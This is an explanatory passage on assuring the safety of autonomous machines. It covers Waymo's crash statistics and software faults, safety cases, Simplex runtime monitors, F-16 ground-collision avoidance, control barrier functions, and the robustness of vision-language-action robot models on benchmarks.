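Waymo's crash record did not worsen during these months. Waymo reported 92 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers for the period to December 2025. The figure rose to 94 per cent in the update to March 2026, which Waymo (2026) published in June, and to 95 per cent three months later.

The school-bus violations are consistent with the fleet's low crash rate because none of them caused a collision, so the crash count includes none of them. Even if one car had seriously injured a child in Austin, the number of serious-injury crashes would have risen only from three to four, and the reduction would have gone from 95 to 93 per cent. The average weights each kind of driving by how often it occurs, and a car seldom meets a school bus with its stop arm out. A rule about such buses could fail badly and the average would still be excellent,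 because the fleet does so well at intersections, where it had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404.

Someone deciding whether to allow robotaxis in a city should give the average a lot of weight, since it suggests that the cars prevent many injuries. But a school district needs to know what the cars will do at its bus stops, and the average is nearly useless for that. The district's own cameras provided much better evidence, because they recorded each violation at those stops, whether or not anyone was hurt.

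The published comparison also leaves out freeways, and Waymo's 271 million miles on city streets were little help in predicting the problems its cars had there. In June 2026 Waymo recalled software that, according to NHTSA, might let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. It did not have a fix ready, so it restricted freeway driving. On 5 November a Waymo car drove into a construction zone, and the next day another tried to overtake California Highway Patrol officers who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then suspended driverless freeway operation, as SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* (2026) reports, and Waymo paused its freeway rides in other states too.

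### What a software update does to the evidence

The school-bus fault came from a change after testing, the kind that worries Tikhanychev, although engineers made this change and the car did not learn it by itself.

Waymo drove the 271 million miles using many software versions. It argues that combining them is justified because researchers who study automatic emergency braking routinely combine systems from several manufacturers, and because splitting the miles by version would leave too few in each group for firm conclusions. Both reasons are fair for measuring how robotaxis have affected road safety so far. The combined record is evidence about how Waymo develops and approves software. It is a reason to expect that the next version will also be good, but not that it will be free of a particular rare fault.

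The affected software was in general use for about seven weeks before the fix began to go out. At two million miles a week, the fleet covered roughly 15 million miles in that time. Human drivers would have had about 57 injury crashes over that distance, so it would soon have been clear if this version was no better than they are. But they would have had only about three serious-injury crashes. Even if nobody had died, the formula would show only that the death rate was below 20 per 100 million miles, which is 18 times the national average. The evidence for each version is therefore good for common outcomes but very weak for rare ones. Engineers must collect it again for the next version unless they can show that the earlier miles still apply.

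Engineers can recover some of it by replaying the fleet's stored sensor recordings through new software and seeing where its decisions differ from the old ones. This could in principle have worked very well for the school-bus fault. Replaying a recording of a car waiting at a bus would have shown the August release deciding to drive off, provided that somebody was looking for that decision. Once the decisions differ, the recording is less useful, because the people and vehicles in it respond to what the old software did. For example, if the new software edges forward, the pedestrian in the recording does not step back.

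Simulation deals with this by making the other road users react. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Engineers can rerun such situations for each new version of the software, but the results depend on how realistically the simulated road users behave.

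In a staged release, a few cars receive the new version before the rest. This reduces the harm from an obvious fault but gives only limited evidence from real streets. In the autumn of 2025 a Waymo car drove about 650 miles a week on average, so a trial with 30 cars would have covered some 20,000 miles a week. Twelve citations in 15 million miles is one per 1.25 million miles, so 30 cars would have taken more than a year, on average, to receive one, whereas the whole fleet would have received one or two a week. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the release had reached most cars. There were probably more violations than citations, which would shorten these times, but a small trial would still probably have missed the fault unless Waymo had deliberately sent the cars to school bus stops.

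Sifakis and Harel (2022) argue in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* that simulation and testing are the only feasible way to assess a whole autonomous system. Mathematical models cannot cope with the complexity of such a system in its surroundings, they write, and there are no rigorous techniques for validating systems that rely on machine learning from end to end. They add that testing is limited too, because for a car in traffic nobody has a good enough model to measure test coverage against, or a formal definition of what counts as passing. They also point out that changing critical software over the air goes against standard engineering practice.

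"Only" is slightly too strong for small systems, since Bak and Tran analysed two aircraft and their networks as a closed loop, but it seems right for a robotaxi in a city. Sifakis and Harel divide an autonomous system's work into functions that include modelling the surroundings and choosing between conflicting goals. The school-bus fault involved both, because a change in how the car modelled the bus's intentions caused it to put "do not block the bus" ahead of "stay stopped". Each function could have passed its own test, so only testing the two together with a stopped bus would have exposed the problem.

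### Safety cases

If no single method is enough, a developer has to combine several and explain why the combination is convincing. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Narrower claims support the main claim, and test results, analyses or operating records support the narrower claims. For a robotaxi, a narrower claim might be that the car stays stopped for a school bus while its red lights are flashing. The evidence might include measurements of how reliably the perception network detects the lights, simulations of buses on different kinds of road, and replayed logs.

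Waymo decides whether to release software based on a safety case rather than the crash record. The top-level goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk". The company breaks down the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria for each, and evaluates every new version against them before it carries passengers. It then uses the crash record to check whether this process has worked. This order is sensible because a new version has no crash record until it is on the road.

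UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products from the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories, is based on the same idea. It requires the developer to write a safety case, lists subjects the case must address, and calls for independent assessment. The developer must also update the case when the product changes and monitor field data that could show one of its claims to be false. The standard does not set a maximum crash rate or a fixed set of road tests. A UN regulation on automated driving makes a safety case a legal requirement.

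A safety case is weak because the developer writes it and may leave out a hazard or rely on evidence that no longer applies. The claim about school buses was probably sound for Waymo's software in early August 2025, at least with respect to this fault. An engineer could have noticed that the next release undermined the claim only by connecting a change in how the software predicted other drivers' intentions with a feature for making way and a rule about stopped buses.

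A useful safety case also has to cover the remote agents who answer the car's questions. On 12 January the car's behaviour was only as reliable as the answer it got from an agent in Michigan. If a safety case relies on such answers, the developer needs to measure how often agents get them wrong, for instance by mixing recorded scenes of school buses into the agents' ordinary requests.

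## Automatic ground collision avoidance: a simple monitor over a complex system

Engineers have to collect new evidence about rare events for every Waymo release. They could avoid much of this work if the robot's safety did not depend on the software that keeps changing. One way to do this is to leave the complex controller unproven and verify only a small runtime monitor and the backup it switches to. Fighter jets have carried a monitor of this kind since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over an F-16 that is about to hit the ground, and its maker credits it with saving 13 pilots. But it guards against a pilot's mistakes rather than a neural network's, and the ground is unusually easy to avoid.

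### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, published the general idea in 2001 as "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Sha explains it with a sorting problem in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008). Suppose a programmer has a slow sorting program that is verified and a fast one that is too complex to verify. A small verified routine lets the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or change any. The routine then checks in one pass that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is therefore always correct, regardless of how the fast program works, and Sha remarks that even a human could do the sorting in its place.

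A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because whether it was right depends on what happens later. Sha's Simplex architecture checks something easier, which is whether a simple controller could still rescue the machine after the command:

1. The main controller, which nobody has verified, proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state the machine would be in after that command.
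3. If the trusted backup could keep the machine safe from that state, the command goes through, even if it looks odd.
4. If the backup could not, or if no command arrives in time, the backup takes control.

A state is recoverable if the backup can keep the machine safe from there. The machine starts in a recoverable state, and the monitor passes only commands that lead to another recoverable state. When it rejects a command, the backup takes over while the machine is still in a recoverable state. By induction, the machine stays safe whatever the main controller does.

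This argument doesn't depend on the main controller's code, so the undecidability theorem doesn't apply to it. A monitor could contain even the car that starts to ignore red lights once it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, as long as the monitor can detect red lights by itself.

According to Sha, engineers do have to verify that faults in the main controller cannot corrupt the monitor or the backup, that both run on time, and that the backup works despite every fault the engineers have allowed for. His group proposed putting the backup on a separate chip, where an operating system crash cannot affect it.

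Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has two flight controllers. One is complex and was new with the aircraft. The other uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which by 2008 had been in service for more than 25 years. The new controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the old one can handle. Butler and Finelli rejected a different remedy, in which several teams each write a version of the program and the versions vote. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo summarises Sha's 2001 paper as saying that reliability depends less on how different the versions are than on having a simple and reliable core.

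### How Auto GCAS decides when to take over

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. A hard turn can drain the blood from a pilot's head until he passes out, and a pilot in cloud or darkness can lose track of which way is up. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), ground collisions account for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. The laboratory developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with NASA and Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16.

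The aircraft carries a digital map of the terrain and uses GPS to locate itself on it. The software continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began immediately, and compares that path with the terrain. The recovery is always the same maneuver, which Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes as a roll until the wings are level, followed by a 5 g pull-up that presses the pilot into the seat with five times his normal weight.

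A rough calculation shows why the trigger cannot be a fixed altitude. If an aircraft diving at an angle θ keeps a constant speed V and pulls n g with its wings level, the height it loses before it levels out is

(V²/g) · ln((n − cos θ) / (n − 1))

where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. At 200 metres per second and 5 g, the aircraft loses about 134 metres from a 30-degree dive and 480 metres from a 60-degree dive. If it first has to roll upright, each second of rolling in the steeper dive costs another 173 metres.

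The software adds a safety margin to the terrain height to cover errors in the map and the height lost while the computers process and pass on the command. A guide by the FAA VAIL project (the FAA is the American aviation regulator) puts this margin at only a couple of hundred feet. If the aircraft in the 60-degree dive managed only 4 g, it would lose 148 metres (nearly 490 feet) more height than predicted and hit the ground. The method therefore works only because engineers know very precisely how an F-16 responds to its controls.

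A larger margin would also cause needless pull-ups, because fighter pilots fly low on purpose. Pilots would then switch the system off and lose its protection. The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. Before the system takes over, it checks itself for errors. According to the FAA VAIL project, it does nothing if it cannot confirm that the danger is real or that acting would make things safer. Like Uber's software in Tempe, Auto GCAS waits to avoid false alarms, but its designers calculated how long it can safely wait.

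Pilots wanted final authority over their aircraft, so the early test versions always let them override the recovery. The team changed its mind after testing. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes the NASA engineer Mark Skoog, who found that even a slight override in the wrong direction could push the aircraft below its minimum altitude. According to Lockheed Martin, the system in service still has an override. This lets the pilot, who is the main controller here, defeat the backup, which Sha's first condition was meant to prevent.

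### The record since 2014

Before the system entered service, a test team flew 141 hours and made about 1,600 automatic recoveries, some among the peaks and canyons of the Sierra Nevada, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Even if every recovery had succeeded, by the formula used for Waymo's miles that would show with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about one in 530 fails. That is good enough for a system that acts only when the alternative is a crash, but it would be poor for software that had to save a robot several times a day.

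By the latest count, the system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Tal Galor, who heads Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary, gave those figures in December 2026 when she announced a contract to fit Israel's F-16s with the system, as both JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* and NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) report. An undated page, AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Lockheed Martin also credits the system with saving the pilot of an F-22 in Alaska in June 2020, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*.

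Each counted save rests on a judgement that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, and the maker has an interest in a high total. Some cases are hard to dispute, though. Lockheed Martin describes a student pilot training with the Arizona Air National Guard who lost consciousness in a high-speed manoeuvre. The system rolled his diving jet upright and began to pull up, and he regained consciousness in time to complete the recovery. The simple software did this without any information about why the pilot had stopped flying.

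AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes, but only on aircraft that have it. Popular Science found it on roughly two-thirds of the US Air Force's F-16s. In January 2026 Taiwan still had 139 upgraded F-16s without it. Chin (2026) reported in *All F-16s to get ground collision avoidance systems* that one had just disappeared off the coast after its pilot showed signs of disorientation. Even a well-verified backup is useless if it cannot operate the aircraft's controls. An air force general explained that part of the difficulty is making a digital system work in an aircraft of fundamentally analogue design.

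### Control barrier functions

Auto GCAS does nothing until the last moment and then takes over completely. On a robot that works near people all day, engineers may prefer a monitor that intervenes gradually, such as a control barrier function.

Let x be the state of the robot, such as its position and speed. Engineers choose a function h so that h(x) ≥ 0 means the state is safe. The monitor then permits only commands that satisfy

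dh/dt ≥ −k·h

where k is a positive constant. The left side is how fast h changes. The safety margin h may shrink, but only in proportion to how much of it remains. If the robot starts with a margin h(0), then after a time t it still has at least h(0)·e^(−kt), which never falls below zero. If the main controller proposes a forbidden command, the monitor substitutes the nearest permitted one.

For example, suppose a robot can change its speed instantly and must stay at least half a metre from a wall. If d is its distance from the wall in metres, then h = d − 0.5. When the robot drives towards the wall at speed v, h shrinks at the rate v, and the condition becomes v ≤ k·(d − 0.5). With k equal to 1 per second, the robot may travel at up to 2 metres per second when it is 2.5 metres away and 1 metre per second at 1.5 metres, and it must stop at half a metre. The monitor changes a commanded speed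 only when it exceeds this limit, and then reduces it to the limit.

Real robots need time to brake, and this makes h harder to choose. A robot 60 centimetres from the wall and moving at 2 metres per second has a positive h, but it cannot brake in time to avoid breaking the rule. A better choice is h = d − 0.5 − v²/2a, which subtracts the braking distance, where a is the deceleration. If the robot brakes fully, d and the braking distance both shrink at the rate v, so h stays constant. Full braking is therefore a permitted command in every safe state. Engineers have to prove that every safe state has a permitted command for any h they choose, and for a machine with many joints this proof is most of the work.

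As with the robot waiter's braking routine, the proof holds only if the robot can decelerate at the assumed rate, a, or faster. By the same stopping-distance formula, a robot moving at 2 metres per second with a braking delay of 0.2 seconds needs 1.4 metres to stop on a floor that allows a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and 2.4 metres on one that allows only 1. If the monitor assumes the better floor and the robot is on the worse one, it brakes 1.4 metres from a person and hits them at about 1.4 metres per second, a brisk walking pace. If the monitor always assumes the worse floor, it brakes a metre too early on the better one, and in a busy corridor it will keep stopping for people who are not in danger.

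### A certificate that survives retraining

The Simplex argument does not depend on what is inside the main controller, so it should work as well for a neural network as for a pilot. In 2017 ASTM, an American standards organisation, published F3269, a standard for this approach, which it calls run-time assurance. ASTM wrote the standard mainly for drones and revised it in 2021. According to the scope of the 2017 edition, as listed by GlobalSpec, complex functions are too challenging for conventional methods of assuring aviation software, which require engineers to trace every function to a requirement and a test.

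Under the current edition of the standard (ASTM, 2021), a manufacturer may use a complex function that nobody has assured, including a car component whose source code is unavailable, but the monitor and the other protective parts must meet the level of assurance set by a safety assessment. The manufacturer can also upgrade the complex function after certification with little further approval. *ASTM F3269*, a conference paper about the standard (listed by the German Aerospace Center, 2021), expects the method to play a role in certifying adaptive controllers and machine learning.

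A simple monitor is the best answer so far to Tikhanychev's worry about robots that change after testing. A developer can retrain the network every night and the proof about the monitor will still hold, as long as the update doesn't change anything the monitor relies on. A monitor that relied on the predictions behind Waymo's school-bus fault would have changed along with them.

Hook and Skoog's *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* traces research on ground collision avoidance from fighter jets to small drones and light aircraft, with highly autonomous aircraft as the goal. The FAA has also examined how to add ground collision avoidance to light aircraft through their existing autopilots. Most of this work still has a pilot to protect. The closest fighter example of a learned controller is the X-62A, a modified F-16 that neural networks have flown in mock dogfights, but it carried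 safety pilots who could take over. Test pilots who expect trouble supervise much better than a bored operator like the one in Tempe, but nobody can verify that they will work as a backup.

The ranking of requirements in Auto GCAS would also be wrong for a learned controller. When in doubt, Auto GCAS does nothing, which makes sense because a trained pilot is usually conscious and has a reason for flying low. Without a pilot, doing nothing leaves unverified software in control. Sha's rule instead rejects any command that might lead to instability. A robot under that rule will stop unnecessarily more often, and its owner will be as tempted as a pilot to switch the monitor off.

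### A drone over a crowd and a robot on two legs

The ground stays still, surveyors have mapped it in advance, and a single number, the aircraft's height above it, measures the danger. Avoiding another aircraft is already much harder. In 2017, AFRL flight-tested a version of the system that also prevents mid-air collisions. But this version needs the position, speed and altitude of every nearby aircraft, and a few years later the laboratory still had no data link suitable for sending that information in service.

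People in a crowd do not transmit their positions, so a drone has to find them with its own sensors. If its monitor uses a trained network to recognise people, the monitor is no longer a small program that engineers can verify, because they cannot verify the network. They can avoid this by having the monitor treat everything that a laser scanner detects as an obstacle. Distance is then easy to measure, but the drone can never get close enough to hand anyone a parcel.

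A crowd can also make the barrier condition impossible to satisfy by moving horizontally. Suppose the drone hovers at head height between two people who walk towards it from opposite sides at speed w, with safety margins h₁ to the person in front and h₂ to the person behind. Its forward speed must be at most k·h₁ − w to satisfy the condition for the person in front, and at least w − k·h₂ for the person behind. Both are possible only if k·(h₁ + h₂) ≥ 2w. If k is 1 per second and people walk at 1.5 metres per second, the two margins must add up to at least 3 metres. In a dense crowd they add up to less, so no horizontal velocity, even zero, satisfies both conditions. The drone can still climb, but that puts it above people's heads.

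From there the drone needs a backup, and cutting the motors is not safe, because a drone that falls from 10 metres lands at 14 metres per second, or 50 kilometres per hour. Hovering is safe only until the battery runs low, and landing requires a patch of ground that stays empty while the drone descends. An F-16 can nearly always escape upwards, into empty air. The drone's operator can provide a similar escape by fencing off landing areas and having the monitor reject any command that would leave the drone without enough charge to reach one. The monitor then depends on a map and a battery gauge instead of guesses about where people will walk. It also needs a cautious allowance for wind and the weight of the parcel, which both affect the drone's range.

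The most immediate hazard for a two-legged robot is falling. Motion sensors can measure how far and how fast its body is leaning, so this hazard is easier to measure than the drone's. But a safe backup is difficult to provide, because an emergency stop that cuts the power makes a wheeled robot stand still but makes a walking robot collapse, possibly onto a child.

A textbook model treats a walking robot as a weight on top of a massless leg. If the weight is at height z and moves forward at speed v, the robot can come to rest only by putting its foot a distance v·√(z/g) ahead of the weight. With the weight 1 metre up and moving at 1 metre per second, that is 0.32 metres. To stop safely, the robot therefore has to take another step, which requires working motors, a good estimate of its balance and a firm place for the foot. A staircase may have no such place, and on a wet floor the foot may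 slip, in which case the model no longer describes the motion. A backup that can handle this begins to resemble the walking software it is supposed to replace, but Simplex depends on the backup being simpler than that software.

Designers can make the backup easier to design by restricting the main controller. A four-legged robot that lifts one foot at a time and keeps its weight over the other three can stop at any moment and lower itself to the floor. But it walks slowly, and a customer may well prefer a faster robot that cannot do this.

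The drone and the walking robot are also vulnerable if the monitor uses the same camera as the main controller, because one blinded lens can mislead both systems. Auto GCAS checks its own systems for errors, but a camera that misses a pedestrian usually produces no error message. A separate sensor, such as a laser rangefinder or a pressure-sensitive bumper, provides less information but is unlikely to fail at the same moment for the same reason. Even with perfect sensors, engineers have to establish when the backup maneuver is safe. The backup maneuver for Cruise's cars was to pull over, which was dangerous with a pedestrian under the car.

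### Generating monitors from models of the software

People also make mistakes when they write monitors. In *Monitoring ROS2*, Perez, Mavridou and colleagues (2022) warn that an error in the monitoring software can threaten a whole mission. Their tools translate requirements written in a restricted form of English into temporal logic, then generate monitors that run in ROS 2, a widely used system for passing messages between the parts of a robot's software. *Formalizing the Execution Context of Behavior Trees for Runtime Verification* (2021) derived monitors from a robot's task requirements and tried the method on a real robot.

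Kondratyev, Kazyura and Meshcheryakov (2026), of Lipetsk State Technical University in Russia, measured how much such monitors catch and how much overhead they add. In their simulation, a humanoid robot shows visitors round a laboratory, waits for stragglers and raises an alarm when its battery falls below 30 per cent. They compared two kinds of monitor. A property monitor checks a written rule, such as that the alarm must be raised within a set time of the battery running low. A model monitor, which needs no written rules, runs the developers' design for a component (a diagram of states and transitions) alongside the finished component and reports any differences.

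The researchers injected six faults, one at a time. The model monitors detected all six, and the property monitors detected three. In one case, the alarm component gave random replies and never passed the alarm on. The property monitors missed this because their rules only checked whether the software had called the component, not what the component did next.

The model monitors were slow because they intercepted messages and held up the robot's software during each check. One pass through the robot's decision logic took about 30 milliseconds without monitors, 37 with property monitors only and 864 with both kinds. A robot moving at 2 metres per second travels 1.7 metres in 864 milliseconds, which is further than its stopping distance on a good floor. The researchers consider the delay acceptable for choosing the next exhibit but possibly not for avoiding collisions. They expect a different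 way of reading the messages to remove most of the delay. They have not yet tried the monitors on a physical robot or with several faults at once.

These monitors raise an alert but have no backup to switch to. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) instead takes a description of what each part of the robot can do and generates the supervisor that directs the robot's tasks. Any mistake in the design carries over into the monitor or the supervisor.

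A model monitor also requires a design to compare the software with. The Lipetsk researchers had a diagram for each component they monitored because the developers had drawn one before generating the code. Nobody draws such a diagram for a neural network that turns camera images into movements, so researchers have to detect its failures using examples of how it behaves when it succeeds and when it fails.

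## Robots run by vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot movements. In the robot waiter, one such model could replace the program that spots beckoning customers, the planner that breaks an order into tasks and the routine that closes the gripper. The owner could ask for something new, such as wiping a table, without hiring a programmer. But engineers would lose the boundaries between these components, which are most of the places where they could state and verify a requirement.

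### From pixels and words to joint angles

π₀ ("pi zero"), from the company Physical Intelligence, is a convenient example because its weights are public. The software cuts each camera image into small squares and converts each square into a list of numbers called a token. It converts the words of the instruction into tokens as well. A transformer then passes information between the tokens many times over, so that the tokens for a bottle in the picture can pick up information from the word "bottle". A second part of the network, the action expert, combines the result with the current positions of the robot's joints and produces a movement.

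The model outputs each movement as a list of numbers. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes actions of 6 numbers for a cheap single arm and 14 for a pair of arms, with one number for each joint and gripper. According to *FailureSpot* (2026), π₀ predicts 50 actions at a time, and the robot carries out the first five before the model predicts again from new images. OpenVLA, an older open model, predicts one action at a time and generates its numbers in sequence, much as a language model generates words.

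π₀ uses a method called flow matching, which starts from random numbers and shifts them towards a sensible movement in small steps. To train it, engineers take a demonstrated movement A and random noise ε, and blend them in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

x = (1 − t)·ε + t·A

As t grows, x moves in a straight line from the noise to the demonstration, and its rate of change is A − ε. The network receives x, t and the tokens, and learns to output A − ε. If the demonstrated angle of one joint is 30 degrees and the noise is −10, then x is 10 at the halfway point and the correct output is 40. When the robot is working there is no demonstration, so the software sets x to fresh noise and repeatedly adds a small fraction of the network's output to x until t reaches 1.

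Because the noise differs each time, the same images and instruction can lead to different movements. Freezing the weights therefore does not make π₀ deterministic, and the model may fail a test it has already passed.

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes the usual stages of training. The network first learns from images paired with text, then learns to imitate robot demonstrations, many of which people record by operating a robot remotely. Some developers add a stage that rewards preferred behaviour, but this is expensive, and a physical robot can do damage while it tries out actions. The imitation stage scores the network only on how closely its actions match the demonstrator's, with no separate penalty for harm. Skilled demonstrators presumably make few dangerous mistakes, such as dropping a knife near a child, so the network gets few examples of how to respond to one.

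Vision-language-action models have billions of parameters. The language model inside ABot-M0, a recent example, has about four billion. That is nearly 30 times as many as the largest image classifier in the 2026 verification competition, and more than 50,000 times as many as the small transformers that were still hard for the tools to verify. Manganaris and colleagues observe that many verifiers handle only shallow or moderately deep networks with simple neurons.

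In autumn 2026 Nguyen and colleagues compared five open models: π₀'s successor π₀.₅, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, MolmoAct2, G0.5 and LingBot-VLA v2. Google DeepMind has the Gemini Robotics models, and companies such as Generalist AI and Skild AI have published impressive demonstrations. The tests described below mainly cover open models, so private systems may well do better.

### What happens when the camera moves

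For years, developers have reported results on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Many models now succeed more than 95 per cent of the time. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, apart from shifts in the objects' positions that are too small to see. A network can therefore score well by memorising movements.

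In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, changing one test condition at a time. The table gives the success rates of four of the models in per cent.

| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π₀ | π₀-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5 | 97.1 | 94.2 | 85.5 |
| Camera position | 1.1 | 59.7 | 15.8 | 66.4 |
| Arm's starting position | 4.1 | 37.2 | 6.6 | 24.8 |
| Wording of the instruction | 26.8 | 81.5 | 61.0 | 63.3 |
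| Lighting | 4.4 | 85.8 | 79.6 | 73.0 |
| Background | 25.3 | 92.4 | 78.5 | 67.7 |
| Image noise | 19.3 | 76.7 | 79.4 | 75.8 |
| Layout of objects | 31.6 | 77.1 | 70.4 | 70.3 |

Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, but they moved some cameras to twice the original distance and swung others round by as much as 75 degrees. The results for the arm's starting position are harder to excuse, because a working robot usually starts a task with its arm wherever the previous task left it.

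The models performed fairly well when instructions were reworded, partly because some of them were ignoring the instructions. When OpenVLA-OFT received no instruction at all, its success rate on one group of tasks hardly changed. When the instruction asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, models still tended to go for the soup, and their success rate fell almost to zero. The training data may be the cause, since a network that always sees the same scene with the same task doesn't need the words to identify the task. This matters for control because an owner who shouts "put the knife down" is relying on the words to change the robot's movement.

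Zhou and colleagues found the same weakness by changing the objects, their positions, the instructions, the tasks and the surroundings. Scores above 90 per cent fell to zero in several conditions. With the objects in new positions, π₀.₅ still succeeded in 38 per cent of trials on one group of tasks, while OpenVLA and π₀ never did. When the researchers took the salad dressing away, the arm still reached for the dressing's usual place and closed on air. A model could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on as separate tasks, but it failed when given both in one instruction.

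### Have newer models closed the gap?

Newer models have closed part of the gap on these particular changes. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that ABot-M0 scored 96.75 per cent on LIBERO and 80.03 per cent on the 10,030 variants in LIBERO-Plus, without training on any of them. In 2025, Fei and colleagues needed more than 20,000 varied demonstrations to raise a version of OpenVLA-OFT from 67.9 to 79.5 per cent. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a model that expresses its movements relative to the observed scene instead of in fixed room coordinates. It scored 69.7 per cent with a moved camera and 66.0 per cent with a new starting position. No model in the 2025 benchmark had reached 50 per cent with a new starting position.

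Progress is uneven, though. The success rate of the model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does not fall when somebody rephrases the instruction, but it drops to 9.8 per cent when the camera moves.

Researchers also keep finding other changes that make these models fail more often. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, tested seven models under 22 kinds of disturbance, including blurred images, noisy joint readings and late commands. Success rates fell from 79–97 per cent to 40–63 per cent. Late commands alone reduced every model's success rate by at least two-fifths of its normal level. π₀.₅, the best of the seven, kept 67 per cent of its normal success rate under mild motion blur and 0.5 per cent under strong blur.

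Training on more varied images helps with only some of these problems. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) varied the robot's hardware and found that training on visual changes did not protect nine models against faults that leave the camera image unchanged, such as a motor that responds more weakly. After Fei and colleagues' retraining, the success rate rose by 37 percentage points with a moved camera but by only 9 with a new starting position.

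Vision-language-action models do much worse on real robots than on LIBERO. In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 18 tasks, such as plugging in a charger and hanging up mugs, after training them for each robot. The best model, π₀.₅, succeeded in 12.8 per cent of trials. Experienced people operating the same robots by remote control succeeded every time, so the hardware was capable of the tasks.

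Nguyen and colleagues tested robots at 124 sites, including homes, libraries and food courts, where evaluators made up tasks on the spot. They tested the five open models and three general-purpose AI models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Without extra training, no system succeeded more than 13 per cent of the time in any category of task. The success rate was 31 per cent on the easiest tasks and 0.4 per cent on the hardest.

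They then gave each of the five open models 100 demonstrations of every task, recorded on the same robot in the same place as the test. This completely changed the results for some robots, but not for the humanoid.

| Test of π₀.₅ | Success rate |
|---|---|
| LIBERO, no disturbance | 97% |
| LIBERO-MOR, disturbed | 63% |
| RoboDojo, simulated tasks | 7% |
| RoboDojo, real tasks | 13% |
| RoboColosseum after 100 demonstrations, two-armed robot | 94% |
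| RoboColosseum after 100 demonstrations, humanoid | 0% |

A buyer who sees only the first row will badly misjudge what the robot can do in a kitchen. The 94 per cent is more useful because it comes from real hardware, but it applies to five tasks in a familiar place. Even a robot that succeeded in all 25 trials of one task could still have a failure rate as high as about 12 per cent, by the formula used for Waymo's miles.

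A model's rank before the extra training did not reliably predict its rank afterwards on any of the three kinds of robot that allowed the comparison. The tasks also changed, so the training may not be the only cause. Still, an assessor who had approved the best general model could not have assumed that it would remain the best after a customer adapted it.

All these tests concern accidental changes, and somebody who set out to mislead a robot could probably do more harm.

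### A sponge and a knife

*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that the benchmarks measure how well a model copes with new conditions and do not measure safety. A robot that fetches scissors for a toddler has succeeded at its task and one that drops a sponge has failed, even though only the first has done something dangerous. The RoboColosseum evaluators stopped two series of trials for safety, one after a single attempt at a drawer task and the other after nine attempts at a microwave task, but they recorded the remaining trials simply as failures.

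Suppose a household robot wipes a table with a sponge while a child sits beside it. The arm swings back and forth at 0.3 metres per second, and the sponge sometimes brushes the child's sleeve. If the gripper held a kitchen knife instead, the same movement could cut the child badly. A specification that refers only to joints, speeds and distances must therefore either allow the movement in both cases or forbid it in both.

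An engineer could add a rule in temporal logic:

□(holding something sharp → at least 0.5 metres from every person)

The software now has to recognise sharp things, including broken glass and the lid of a tin. The rule also forbids the robot from handing anyone scissors, so it needs an exception for handing things over, and that exception needs a condition about who is reaching for them. None of this covers hot soup, bleach or a peanut biscuit for a child with an allergy. A pan left with its handle over the edge of the stove may scald somebody ten minutes later, when the robot is in another room.

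If the robot treated every object as a knife, it would not need to make most of these distinctions, but, like the parcel drone, it could then never hand anything over. Limits on speed and force are worth having because they make many mistakes less serious, but they cannot replace the requirement "do not harm anyone".

### ASIMOV and written rules for robots

Google DeepMind treats this as a problem of "semantic safety", meaning the countless common-sense constraints on what a robot should do among people. The models' training data covers a large share of the internet and includes many of these constraints in writing. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced *ASIMOV*, a benchmark that attempts to measure how well a model applies them. It consists of questions about pictures and written scenarios, and some of the scenarios come from records of real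 injuries. A model's score is the proportion of its safe-or-unsafe answers that agree with people's judgements.

*Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that the general model Gemini 2.0 Flash and the robot-oriented Gemini Robotics-ER performed similarly, and describes both as showing strong understanding. The developers had trained the robot-oriented model on questions of this kind, so its result is weaker evidence about hazards the questions leave out. ASIMOV-2.0, which Google DeepMind released with *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), covers more of the rare injuries. It adds generated videos and questions about how severe a risk is and what an action would lead to.

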